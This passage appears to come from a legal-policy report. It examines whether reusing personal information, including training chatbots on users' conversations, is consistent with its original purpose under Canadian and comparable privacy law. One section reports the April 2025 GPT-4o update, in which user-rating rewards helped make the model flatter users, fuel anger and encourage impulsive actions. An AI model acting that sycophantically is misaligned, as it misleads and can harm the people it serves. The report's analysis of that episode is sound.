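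The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) intervened in the case without taking a side on the outcome. In its *Factum of the Intervener, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2014), the OPC asked the Court to read the consistent-use exception narrowly. The Act has quasi-constitutional status, and courts normally interpret the rights in such a statute broadly and the exceptions narrowly. The OPC also doubted that someone who had chosen not to join a union would expect her employer to give the union her home address. It wanted recruitment drives and political campaigns kept outside the exception, and it pointed out that the union could reach people by email or through a website.

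The OPC proposed six principles. It wanted courts to read exceptions narrowly and to consider how sensitive the information was, how well the recipient would protect it, and whether a less intrusive method existed. Disclosure would cover only the minimum needed, and the two purposes would have to be "so closely related" that the person would reasonably expect the use. The Court's test includes only the last of these principles, in a weaker form. The connection need only be "sufficiently direct", and the person need only expect that the information *could* be used in the new way. Many employees might think it possible that their employer would give their number to a union, but not expect it to.

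The Treasury Board's definition, which the Federal Court of Appeal had cited in Bernard's case, is closer to the OPC's wording. A department that follows the Board's definition today therefore applies a somewhat stricter test than the Supreme Court requires.

### How other laws word the same limit

Other legislatures have faced the same problem and chosen different conditions. The table compares their rules with the Bernard test.

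| Rule | Connection to the original purpose | Other conditions | Stricter than Bernard on | Looser than Bernard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, public bodies | Reasonable and direct | Necessary for a statutory duty or an authorised program | Need | Expectation, which is only a guideline |
| Quebec, private companies | Direct and relevant | Cannot be commercial or philanthropic prospecting | Marketing and fundraising | Expectation, which the section does not mention |
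| US Privacy Act, as read in *Britt* | A "meaningful degree of convergence" | The agency must publish the use | How the original purpose is identified | Uses inside the agency |
| EU, Article 6(4) | Any link, as one factor among several | Context, type of data, consequences and safeguards | Sensitivity and harm | Certainty, since no single factor decides |

British Columbia's rule has the most practical guidance. The Government of British Columbia's *Section 34*, a manual page last updated in 2016, gives the example of a public body that lends people money while they retrain. Recovering the loans is consistent with making them, so the body may pass borrowers' details to another public body that collects its debts, and that body may pass them to a private collection agency. Each may disclose only what the next one needs to find the borrowers and arrange repayment. The lender may not help a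 bank find the same people to collect a debt they owe the bank. A health ministry may check samples of patients' records to see whether its vaccination program works, but a hospital may not use patients' details to ask them for donations without their consent.

The necessity condition can exclude uses that pass the Bernard test. Even if a use follows naturally from the original purpose and people expect it, the public body needs consent if it could run its program without that use. How much this restricts a public body depends on how it defines the program. If the program's purpose is to use certain information, that information will almost always be necessary.

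Section 12 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act is the closest existing model for a version of section 7 of the federal Privacy Act that binds companies. OpenAI relied on its wording in the joint investigation. Some uses have separate grounds, including fraud prevention and research with de-identified information. Unusually, the rule prevents a company from defending marketing to people as a consistent purpose, however close the connection. Under a test based on expectation, a practice could become more acceptable simply because companies had made it common, but Quebec's exclusion applies however common such marketing becomes.

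The US Privacy Act of 1974 permits an agency to disclose a record for a "routine use". *Routine Uses Brief 07* (2026), from the public data users' association APDU, defines this as disclosing a record outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected it, not as the agency's normal daily tasks. "Agency" means the whole department, so a transfer from the FBI to another part of the Department of Justice would not be a routine use. The compatibility requirement therefore restricts how a large department uses its own files much less than section 7 of the Canadian Act does.

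The leading interpretation comes from *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service*, in which Judge Sloviter (1989) wrote for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. Naval investigators had passed information from an investigation of Stephen Britt to his employer, the immigration service, where he was a special agent. The court based the purpose of collection on why the investigators had collected the information about Britt in particular, which was to investigate a possible crime. It refused to treat the routine uses that an agency has to publish as part of that purpose. It found that helping an employer judge Britt's suitability was too different from investigating a possible crime.

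American courts have not all accepted this reading. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, cited *Britt*'s "meaningful degree of convergence" but noted that it had never itself decided what "compatible" means. In an earlier case in that court, about a union's request for Postal Service records, Judge Silberman suggested that a disclosure might be compatible as long as it did not frustrate the purpose of collection. Most reuse of old records would pass that test, because reusing a record rarely frustrates the purpose of collecting it.

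Article 6(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead requires a company or public body that wants to reuse data without consent or specific legal authority to consider any link between the original and new purposes, the context of collection (especially its relationship with the person), the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards, such as encryption. The list is not exhaustive, and the regulation assigns no weights. For the Halifax woman's message to a chatbot, her brother's depression would count as a separate factor, because health data receive special protection. Under *Bernard*, sensitivity matters only if it changes what a reasonable person would expect. But a company that carries out the European assessment itself might decide that good encryption makes up for a weak link, whereas under *Bernard* safeguards cannot replace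 a direct connection.

### Three Canadian disputes

The three best-known Canadian disputes over government reuse of data all ended without anyone approving the new use as consistent. In one, the courts relied on another ground in the Act. The second never reached a court. In the third, the regulator rejected the consistent-use argument but still found that the institution had complied with section 7.

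In the 1990s, people arriving in Canada by air filled in a customs declaration card. Customs gave the Canada Employment Insurance Commission each traveller's name, date of birth, postal code, purpose of travel, and dates of departure and return. The Commission matched these electronically against its list of people claiming unemployment benefits, most of whom could not receive them while abroad. It kept the matches to recover overpayments and impose penalties.

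According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Privacy Act (Can.) (Re)* (2000), the card stated until April 1997 that the government would use the answers for customs control and statistics. Customs then replaced that sentence with a reference to information bank number RC PPU 043, so the card no longer described any use. A traveller who looked up the bank in the government's index would have found that other departments could use the answers to administer and enforce federal statutes.

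The Supreme Court heard two appeals on the same day in November 2001 (Supreme Court of Canada, 2001). *Smith v. Canada* is the better-known name, but Deborah Smith's appeal was about the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Privacy Commissioner's appeal raised the Privacy Act question.

The government relied on paragraph 8(2)(b), which permits disclosure for any purpose that another federal statute authorises. Here that statute was the Customs Act, which let the minister authorise the release of customs information. The Commissioner argued that every disclosure under the paragraph had to be for the original purpose or a consistent one. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because that reading would have left the paragraph with little effect. It also distinguished uses under paragraph 7(a), which are related to the purpose of collection, from uses under paragraph 7(b), which need not be.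 The Supreme Court adopted these reasons in full, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Act (Can.) (Re), 2001 SCC 89* (2014).

The trial judge had ruled against the government in 1999 without accepting the Commissioner's reading. According to Justice Canada's *Annotated Privacy Act* (1999), she also thought that paragraph 8(2)(b) was very broad, but she objected that the minister had issued a blanket authorisation without limiting the disclosure. The Court of Appeal looked at a later agreement, from 1997, under which the Commission could use the data only to administer unemployment insurance and could not pass them to third parties. The agreement also provided for an audit trail, limits on which staff had access, and eventual destruction of the data.

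No court therefore had to decide whether the matching was a consistent use. For the older cards, the matching probably would have failed the test *Bernard* later set. Claimants knew they had to report absences from Canada, and some may have expected the Commission to check. But they would have had little reason to expect it to check using an answer they had given for customs control.

The Longitudinal Labour Force File was much larger. Human Resources Development Canada, then responsible for employment programs, had built it from many sources, including income tax records, and kept it for possible research. In May 2000, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Looking back, moving forward* (2000) reported that the file held up to 2,000 pieces of information about each of more than 30 million Canadians, roughly the whole population. Commissioner Bruce Phillips called it a "de facto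 citizen profile" and admitted that successive commissioners had wrongly assured the public that no such federal profile existed. The department dismantled the file within weeks.

Testing one use at a time works badly for a file like this, because most of the risk comes from combining the data. A transfer of tax data for labour research could pass as a consistent use or under the Act's research ground, and so could the next transfer from another program. But few people who file a tax return would expect a department to assemble 2,000 facts about them. Public pressure ended the file. A lawsuit under the Act could not have, because, as the OPC told the Supreme Court in *Bernard*, the Act lets people go to court when an institution refuses them access to their own information, but not when it improperly collects, uses or discloses it. This also helps explain why there are so few rulings on consistent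 use.

The Canada Post dispute began when a man in Toronto received an advertisement from a local restaurant, addressed to him by name and with his suite number, which was not in the telephone directory. Canada Post had taken his name and street address from the directory and added the suite number from mail it had delivered to him. It used such data in a marketing program that let advertisers choose recipients by some 1,200 attributes, such as marital status or an interest in golf. Canada Post gave the mailing lists to the contractors who sent out the mail, not to the advertisers.

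Canada Post first argued that correcting addresses helped it deliver the mail, so the marketing lists served that purpose or a consistent one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Post’s collection and use of personal information for marketing purposes* (2023) applied the Supreme Court's test and rejected this argument because the lists were not connected directly enough to delivering mail for people to expect their information to be used this way.

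Canada Post also argued that marketing had been one of its original purposes. Its public index entry for a bank called "Address Accuracy and Delivery of Mail" mentioned mail marketing lists. The OPC accepted this argument, partly because Canada Post's governing statute gives it broad discretion over its services. It therefore found that Canada Post had complied with section 7, although it did not believe that most Canadians knew about the program.

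The OPC instead found a breach of section 5, the rule that information used in decisions about people should be collected directly from them unless they authorise another source. Canada Post argued that selling mailing lists involved no such decisions. The OPC replied that putting someone on a list was a decision that directly affected them, because they then received advertising. It also found that neither accepting mail nor failing to use a little-known opt-out counted as authorisation. It recommended that Canada Post stop until it had people's authorisation, and suggested that a well-designed mailing to every household, with an easy way to opt out, would be enough.

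Canada Post refused at first. In February 2024, after an internal review, it still maintained that the program had always complied with the Act, but announced that it would stop combining directory listings with its delivery data to complete addresses (Canada Post, 2024). It also stopped offering retailers data on online shopping by postal code, which it said had become much less useful.

The finding exposes a weakness in section 7. The use was too remote from delivering mail to count as consistent, yet it was lawful under that section because of a few words in an index that hardly anyone reads. Quebec's ban on treating marketing as a consistent purpose would not by itself have prevented this, because it does not apply to a purpose a company had from the start.

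### Questions to put to a new use

Together, the statutes and cases suggest an order in which to examine any proposed use:

1. What purpose did the institution give when it collected the information, and could the person have seen it? The old customs card gave a purpose that a traveller could read while filling it in, and the new card gave only a reference number.
2. Is the new use part of that purpose? If it is, section 7 permits it whatever people expect, although the institution may have broken the rules on notice or direct collection, as Canada Post did.
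3. If it is not, how directly does the new use follow from the purpose? Collecting a debt follows from making the loan. Asking a former patient for a donation does not follow from treating them.
4. Would a reasonable person in that position, knowing what the institution had told them, expect the use?
5. Does the new use need this information, in this form and amount, or would something less intrusive work?
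6. What could happen to the person as a result, especially if someone combines the information with other records?
7. If the use is not consistent, does consent or another legal ground permit it? In the customs case, another federal statute was enough.

Only the third and fourth questions belong to the Supreme Court's test for a consistent use. The fifth reflects British Columbia's necessity condition and the OPC's argument in *Bernard*, and the sixth is closest to the European factors. A court applying section 7 might consider the fifth and sixth as part of what a reasonable person would expect, but it would not have to. If a legislature wanted courts to decide cases on those two questions, it would need to write them into the rule.

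The first question matters most, because the wording of the purpose largely determines the answers to the next three. In *Bernard*, the purpose was to contact employees about the terms of their employment, and the union's use fit that easily. If the Court had described the purpose as letting the agency reach its own staff, the union would have had a harder case.

A 1994 immigration ruling, summarised by Justice Canada, is more troubling. A refugee claimant objected that Canadian officials might have disclosed his personal information to the Nigerian police. The judge held that any such disclosure would have been a consistent use, because the claimant had provided the information for immigration purposes and officials would have disclosed it to determine his claim. A purpose described that broadly could cover almost anything that helps officials decide a case. A claimant might expect Canada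 to check his story, but he could reasonably be alarmed to learn that it had checked with the police of the country he was trying to leave. Because the Supreme Court has since emphasised expectation, a court might decide the case differently today.

A narrower description can have the opposite effect. In another 1994 case, the government had received the names of people who had financial dealings with an Indian band to arrange the band's funding. The court found nothing to show that giving the names to someone who requested them would be consistent with that purpose.

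The sharpest disagreement is over whether a published description settles what the original purpose was. The OPC accepted Canada Post's index entry as evidence of an original purpose, even though most people did not know about it. In *Britt*, the American court refused to substitute an agency's published list of routine uses for its actual reason for collecting information about the individual. The Canadian approach holds an institution to a published text, but also gives it an incentive to write broad descriptions. The American approach is harder to exploit, but it requires reconstructing why the agency collected each record.

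Judges and regulators also disagree about whose expectations should count. The OPC wanted to give some weight to Bernard's refusal to join the union and her long-standing objection to the disclosure. The Supreme Court used a reasonable employee as its standard, so her own objection did not decide the case. An institution with millions of files could hardly run a program around each person's expectations. But an objective standard gives little protection to people with unusual reasons for caution, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner, unless the rule also lets them refuse.

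## Whether training a model is consistent with answering a user

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Montreal with multiple sclerosis can no longer manage the stairs to her third-floor flat, and she asks a friend to write to her landlord about moving to the ground floor. He gives a chatbot her first name, her diagnosis, the name of the building and the dates of two falls, and asks for a polite but firm letter. The case tests a rule like section 7 of the Privacy Act because the information is medical and most of it is about someone who isn't in the conversation.

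If a rule like the Privacy Act's bound a developer whose stated purpose was only to answer users' messages, that purpose would not cover training. Without consent or another legal ground, any further use would have to be connected to answering the user directly enough that a reasonable person would expect it.

Section 7 protects the individual to whom the information relates, and the diagnosis relates to the friend. She asked for the letter, so she expects her landlord to learn about her illness, and she might not mind that the account holder got help with the wording. But she has never seen the developer's notices. The test is what a reasonable person in her position would expect, so the developer can apply it without meeting her, even if it deals only with the account holder and cannot know what his friends expect.

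### Ten uses of one conversation

The table applies the main questions from the case law to ten things a developer might do with the conversation, starting with the one closest to the letter.

| Use | Does it follow directly from answering him? | Would he and his friend expect it? | Does it need this text? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | It is the original purpose | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
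| Remembering the chat for him | Yes, for the same task | He would, and she might | Yes | Consistent for the same task |
| Fixing a fault | Yes, if the fault affected his chat | Probably | Sometimes | Consistent if limited |
| Screening for abuse | Fairly directly | Yes for software, less so for a human reader | Yes | Consistent |
| Training a safety classifier | Indirectly | Unclear | Only if the text is unusually informative | Uncertain |
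| Fine-tuning the same chatbot | Weakly | He might by now, but she would not | No | Probably not consistent |
| Training a reward model | The rating does, the text only weakly | He might expect it of the rating | Yes, if he rated the reply | Uncertain for the rating, probably not for the text |
| Training a general successor | No | She would not | No | Not consistent |
| Targeting advertising | No | He might, on a free service | Yes | Not consistent |
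| Licensing the data | No | No | No | Not consistent |

Saving the chat lets him reopen it when the landlord replies, which is part of getting help with the letter. A memory feature that carries details into other conversations is harder to justify. If he asks in June about a holiday with the same friend, the chatbot might bring up her diagnosis. He may find that useful, but he supplied the diagnosis for a letter about housing. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which examines persistent AI memory, calls this "contextual migration", meaning that information a company legitimately holds in one setting moves to another with different norms. A user who switched the feature on, knowing what it did, would expect some of this, but the friend still might not.

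If a reply stopped mid-sentence, the user would expect an engineer to find out why, especially if he had reported it. British Columbia allows officials who evaluate a program selective access to the records they need, and the same limit works for the engineer. He may need the user's conversation to reproduce the fault if a made-up letter doesn't cause it, but he doesn't need a year's worth of other people's conversations about illness.

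Most people expect an online service to look for fraud and threats, and software can't screen a message without processing it. Fewer expect a stranger to read it, so human review needs a good reason, such as a credible flag for fraud or a threat. In Quebec, a developer may not have to show that some of this screening and review is consistent with answering the user. The province's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993) separately permits uses that are necessary to prevent and detect fraud, or to assess and improve "protection and security measures".

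### Training for safety

The answers become uncertain when the developer uses the message to train the safety classifier. Unlike screening, which protects the service the man is using now, training protects it from other people later. The connection is still closer than for most training, because a company that is allowed to screen messages needs data to build its screening tool. A classifier also returns a label or a score instead of text, so it is much less likely than a chatbot to repeat the diagnosis to a stranger.

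A classifier that detects abusive messages also has to learn from harmless ones, such as a letter about a flat. Harmless messages that an earlier version flagged by mistake are especially useful. For example, a message about a woman who fell twice could trigger a filter for domestic violence, which would give engineers a good reason to want that message.

According to the joint investigation by the OPC and its provincial partners, OpenAI's fine-tuning aims to make replies more useful and to prevent harmful ones, including replies that reveal private individuals' information. Quebec's regulator, the CAI, recognised that a model needs to learn how personal information fits into language partly so that it can refuse requests for that information. Training on the friend's diagnosis could therefore help protect other people's diagnoses. But if the same training also makes the chatbot better at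 writing letters, a developer could describe almost any training as safety work, so the label "safety" does not show how far a use extends.

A workable rule would let a developer train a classifier on flagged messages, after removing identifying details, if it used the classifier only to screen its own service. Training the chatbot itself would count as ordinary fine-tuning, whatever its aim. The drawback is that abusive users are unlikely to volunteer their chats for that training. A legislature that found this drawback too serious could write a separate safety ground with its own limits instead of stretching the idea of consistency. Quebec's ground for protection and security measures might already cover some of this work, but the same act uses "security measures" for steps that protect personal information, so the ground may cover little more than keeping hackers out.

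### Fine-tuning and user ratings

For fine-tuning, the developer's best comparison is with a public program that reuses its own files. Under the Government of British Columbia's manual, a consistent use can be a "logical outgrowth" of the original one, and some of the examples are generous. A ministry that drops an age limit may reconsider applications it previously rejected. A payroll office may use old records to calculate a retroactive raise, and a school may use grades and team lists to choose award winners. Improving a chatbot with its users' conversations may seem no more remote from the original purpose.

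In each of those examples, however, the public body uses the file to decide something about the person in it, usually to that person's benefit. The manual's vaccination example is closer to fine-tuning, because evaluators look at a sample of patients' records for the sake of the program as a whole. But the evaluators use the records to judge the program, whereas fine-tuning uses the conversation to make the product itself. The man already has his letter, though the next person who asks for one may benefit.

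The OPC and the British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that, when ChatGPT launched, users could not reasonably have expected OpenAI to train on their chats. By May 2026, the OPC accepted that users might expect this for future models, because more people understood how developers train AI and because OpenAI had better safeguards. People had become familiar with the practice partly because developers continued to train on users' chats.

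Reusing the man's letter may therefore meet the expectation part of the test, although the connection between it and improving a chatbot remains weak. His friend's position has changed less, because knowing that chatbots learn from their users' chats would not lead her to expect one to learn from her diagnosis. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the regulators found that OpenAI's filter did not remove people's characteristics, which could include the health of someone other than the user.

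Reward models also use ratings. If the man clicks thumbs-down because the draft was too timid, he presumably wants the developer to address it. Counting his click among the complaints about timid letters is much like fixing a fault. But training a reward model requires the reply he rated as well as the click, and normally his request too, so the diagnosis is included unless somebody removes it.

The effects of such ratings can spread widely, as OpenAI found in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

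Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

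OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made things worse, since people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI used some people's ratings to change a model that it then gave to everyone, but it did not isolate the ratings' effect, so the episode cannot show that they alone caused the problem. In an earlier post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described learning from these ratings as a normal part of shaping the model and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

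Suppose the man gave a thumbs-up to a draft that praised him for being a loyal friend. His click would have almost no effect on its own, but together with similar ratings it could make the chatbot slightly more likely to flatter a stranger who is thinking of stopping her medication. That is a long way from helping him with a letter. He might expect his feedback to improve letters, but not to influence how the chatbot treats someone in her situation.

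### Successors, advertising and licences

A general successor is a later model that the developer can use for many products. It can be hard to distinguish from an update to the same chatbot. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving further training, so a developer could describe almost any new model as an update. It would be better to ask what the new model is for. If businesses will use it to write software or sort job applications, the man's letter has helped to build products unrelated to his request. Many current models already have such uses, which is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning them is consistent with answering him.

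A user's expecting a use is not enough to make it consistent with the original purpose. On a free service, the man might expect to see an advertisement for stairlifts beside his letter, but selling that space to a stairlift company does not follow from helping him write to a landlord. Quebec's exclusion of commercial prospecting would also prevent the developer from defending the advertising as a consistent purpose.

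If the developer licensed the conversation, a company that neither the man nor his friend had dealt with would receive the text and could use it for its own purposes. The Government of British Columbia rejects a much milder example, in which a provincial politician asks a school board for the names of graduates with averages over 80 percent so that she can send them congratulations and literature about her party. Quebec requires consent for disclosure to third parties unless its act provides otherwise, and that consent must be express if the information is sensitive, such as a diagnosis.

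British Columbia's manual requires a public body to ask the person for consent if it cannot tell whether a use, such as those in the middle of the series, meets both of the province's conditions for consistency.

### The argument that training is consistent

A developer could dispute the verdicts on training with an argument along these lines:

1. People who use a chatbot want it to get better.
2. Training uses the same kind of data as answering.
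3. Training leads to no decision about anybody in the data.
4. The service could not improve without it.
5. Training is therefore directly connected to answering, and a reasonable user would expect it.

Most users probably want a better chatbot, but that does not mean they expect to supply the material for improving it. Similarly, students want their university to do well, but British Columbia's manual says the university may not give their details to its fundraising foundation without their consent. The developer could reply that a fundraiser asks students for money, whereas training requires nothing more from users. This distinction is fair for the man but weaker for his friend, whose medical details would go into a product she may never use.

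OpenAI also told the regulators that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training by October 2023. The regulators doubted that this reflected what users wanted, since many were probably unaware of the option. Training on what users like also does not always give them a better product. In the sycophancy episode, users liked a model in testing that OpenAI had to withdraw within days.

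Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is best suited to testing the claim about the same kind of data. Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and the terms on which the information passes, which she calls the transmission principle. If a doctor tells a patient's employer about a symptom the patient described in confidence, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the flow is wrong because the recipient and the terms have changed.

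The man sends a chatbot service medical information about his friend on the understanding that it will help with a letter. When the developer trains on the message, the information is still medical and still about her, but the developer is now the sender, the recipients may include contractors who review training data, and the developer's policy sets the terms. If the model later repeats the diagnosis, strangers become recipients too. Calling it "the same kind of data" therefore leaves out the changes in who sends the information, who receives it, and on what terms.

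The developer's best reply is that chatbots are too new to have settled norms, or that training on chats has already become a norm. Social norms are hard to define, and *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) lists this among the obstacles to putting the theory into practice. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, found that some left the context undefined and others used statutes or survey answers in place of norms. Borrowing the norms from a statute would be circular here, because the question is what the statute should allow.

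But a common practice can still be unacceptable under the theory, because norms must also be judged by the values and goals of the setting. *Position* criticises some of this research for leaving out that step. A person who asks for help with a letter about an illness needs to be frank. If people left out the diagnosis because they feared the developer would train on it, they would get worse letters, even though the training was meant to improve the help they get.

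Contextual integrity cannot simply replace the legal test. *Beyond Disclosure* points out that the legal concept of purpose is narrower than the theory, which considers the people involved, the information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, the engineer who opens the chat to fix a fault might be the friend's neighbour. The purpose would be consistent, but the friend would have good reason to object to her neighbour reading the chat.

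The developer is right that training involves no decision about the friend. Section 7 still covers training, because it also applies to uses that lead to no decision. The lack of a decision may, however, affect what people would expect and how much they would mind. The regulators accepted that separating chats from accounts probably limited what anyone could infer about individual users. But information can harm someone without leading to a decision about them. A reviewer might recognise the friend, and the CAI noted that training could in some cases cause the model to disclose information to other users.

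OpenAI could answer that better filtering makes this rare. It told the regulators that its newer tool found 98 to 99 percent of the personal information in a benchmark test, after being trained on a small part of that benchmark. At that rate, the tool would still miss 10 to 20 items in every thousand. More importantly, filtering would take the text outside section 7 only if nothing left in it could identify the friend, because the text would then no longer be personal information. Otherwise, the developer would still have to show that training was directly connected to answering.

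The OPC and its counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta partly agreed with OpenAI's claim that the service could not improve without user conversations, accepting that fine-tuning may need some of them. But they also found that training on chats was "not integral to the provision of its services", even if it was useful to OpenAI, so OpenAI had to give users a choice about this training.

This finding does not by itself make training inconsistent. Saving a chat history is not essential to writing a letter either, yet it easily meets the test. The regulators were deciding a separate question, whether a company could require people to accept training in order to use ChatGPT. But the finding greatly weakens the argument that training is consistent because it is necessary, since the man would get the same letter whether or not his conversation was used for training.

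Developers also have other ways to improve their models. The regulators' recommendations mentioned synthetic data (artificially generated text) as a way to reduce the personal information in training. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned an extra testing phase for users who chose to give direct feedback. The best counterargument is that volunteers may not behave like other users. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that real-world use helps it find problems its evaluations miss.

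That is a good reason to study real conversations, but a developer can study them without training on them. For example, it could count topics, or let evaluators read a small sample, to learn that many people ask about illness. For the argument to justify training, the developer would have to show that it needs to train on the conversations of people who have not agreed.

### OpenAI's section 12 argument in Quebec

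OpenAI made part of this argument to the CAI when defending ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which allowed training and was on by default. Section 9.1 of Quebec's act, in force since 22 September 2023, covers companies that collect personal information while offering the public a technological product with privacy settings. Those settings must provide the highest level of confidentiality unless the user changes them.

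OpenAI told the CAI that training on chats was a secondary use, and that two exceptions in section 12 allowed it without consent. The exceptions cover purposes compatible with the purpose of collection, and necessary use of de-identified information for study, research or statistics. OpenAI also argued that users had taken a positive step by clicking "continue" and accepting its terms, and that "confidentiality" concerned disclosure to outsiders, not use within the company.

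The CAI answered that section 9.1 applies when a company collects information, while section 12 covers secondary uses, which are a separate stage. An exception in section 12 therefore could not excuse a breach of section 9.1. The CAI added that OpenAI's reading could subject a secondary use to looser conditions than the original purpose of collection. Clicking "continue" let people choose whether to use ChatGPT, but the law required a choice about the more intrusive setting. The CAI also read confidentiality broadly enough to include internal use. It found that OpenAI had broken section 9.1 and recommended that training stay off unless users turned it on.

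On the CAI's reading, a developer whose public chatbot has a training setting must leave it off by default in Quebec, however closely training is connected to answering users. For chats, the CAI did not examine whether training has the "direct and relevant connection" that section 12 requires, or whether training a commercial model counts as research. In an earlier part of the joint report, on web data, the CAI wrote that section 12's exceptions did not apply "in this case", but it gave no reasons there.

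The CAI's treatment of consent suggests that training on chats may not be a secondary use. The CAI found that OpenAI had told account holders about training clearly enough and that their consent was valid. Under section 8.3 of the act, someone who provides information after proper notice consents to the purposes in the notice. Training is then one of the purposes of collection, much as marketing was for Canada Post, and does not have to be connected to any other purpose. OpenAI's reliance on its notices fits this view, but its section 12 argument works only if training is not a purpose of collection. A company may make both arguments as alternatives, but both cannot be right about the same use.

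The research ground may be the more promising of the two for a developer, because Quebec's definition of de-identified information is easy to meet. Information qualifies if no one can any longer identify the person directly from it, although the company must also take reasonable measures to limit the risk of re-identification. Removing the friend's name might meet the definition, even if a neighbour could identify her from the building and the dates of her falls. The developer would still have to show that training was research and that the research needed her information.

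Section 9.1 also has a gap because it applies only to products with privacy settings. A developer might try to avoid it by removing the training setting. The developer would still have to tell people that they can withdraw consent to the use of their information, and have a way to act on their requests, but it could train on their conversations until they asked it to stop.

The CAI made a recommendation instead of an order, and OpenAI disagreed with the regulators' findings. The Privacy Act has no counterpart to section 9.1. If a rule copied from section 7 applied to the Montreal conversation and the developer had not listed training as a purpose, a court would have to decide whether training was consistent with answering the user, which means deciding whether someone who needed a ground-floor flat would reasonably expect a developer to train a chatbot on her diagnosis. The court could not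 avoid that question by pointing to a default setting.

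## When consent is required and what makes it valid

If training on a chat is not consistent with the purpose of answering the user, a developer bound by a rule like section 7 would need consent or another legal ground. Like consistency, consent can be hard to judge, because Canadian privacy law accepts several kinds, and for some of them a person only has to keep using the product.

Consent also works differently under the two federal statutes. Under the Privacy Act, an institution needs consent only to use information beyond its original purpose in a way that no exception covers. Officials must then ask about that particular use and document the answer, so they can hardly treat silence as agreement.

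PIPEDA requires consent to collect, use or disclose personal information, apart from a list of exceptions. The purpose must also be appropriate, even when the person consents. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne repeated both requirements to a parliamentary committee on 23 November, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026).

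A company therefore normally needs consent even to process a message in order to answer it. Few users would want a pop-up asking whether a chatbot may read their question, so PIPEDA has to recognise consent that people give by typing. The dispute with OpenAI was over whether typing a message could also count as consent to using it for training.

### Express, implied and deemed consent, and a protective default

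Someone gives express consent by taking a specific step to allow a specific use, such as ticking a box labelled "train future models on my chats". Implied consent is inferred from what the person did and what they could expect to follow. PIPEDA allows both, but under section 6.1 consent is valid only if the people a company's activities are directed at could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to.

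British Columbia and Alberta specify when a company doesn't need express consent. In British Columbia, consent is implicit if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily provides the information for that purpose. In Alberta's version, called deemed consent, the test is whether it is reasonable that a person would volunteer the information. Both provinces also let a company rely on notice if it explains its purpose in a form people can understand and gives them a reasonable chance to decline. The company may then use the information of anyone who doesn't decline in time, as long as the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is.

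Quebec's rule on privacy settings works differently, because it governs where a setting starts rather than whether somebody has agreed.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Result for training if they ignore the question | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express consent | Takes a step directed at training | No training | PIPEDA and the provincial acts |
| Implied consent | Uses the service when training is something they would expect | Training, unless they opt out | PIPEDA |
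| Deemed consent after notice | Receives a notice and doesn't decline | Training | British Columbia and Alberta |
| Protective default | Nothing | No training | Quebec, for public technological products with privacy settings |

Under the consent guidelines that the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators share, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, the use falls outside people's reasonable expectations, or a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. A developer that wants to rely on implied consent for training therefore has to show that none of these conditions applies.

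### What the regulators found about chats

The OpenAI investigation began in April 2023 with one person's complaint to the OPC. A month later the OPC closed that complaint and opened a wider inquiry with the three provincial regulators. Their staff tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. By January 2024 ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada, according to OpenAI.

The regulators published their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 6 May 2026. According to the *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), they accepted that training on users' chats served an appropriate purpose. But the OPC and the British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent for it. These findings are compatible because a use can be worthwhile on balance and still require permission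 from the people whose information it involves.

OpenAI argued that users had consented because they chose to type their messages and it had told them, through its privacy policy, terms, help pages and on-screen notices, what would happen. All users except those on the website without an account had also clicked "Okay, let's go" or "Continue" after seeing a notice that trainers might review their conversations.

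The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its two western partners examined OpenAI's measures to keep sensitive information out of training. In a notice, OpenAI asked people not to share such information. But account holders saw the notice only once, at sign-up, and people without an account saw it only after sending a first message and receiving a reply. A second person using the same account might never see it. The filter OpenAI used at the time also missed some sensitive details.

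A deeper problem, which the regulators did not discuss, is that some users can't follow the warning and still get the help they want. The man in Montreal can't ask for a letter about his friend's multiple sclerosis without mentioning the illness. A developer that invites people to bring their problems to a chatbot can expect many of them to include sensitive details despite the warning.

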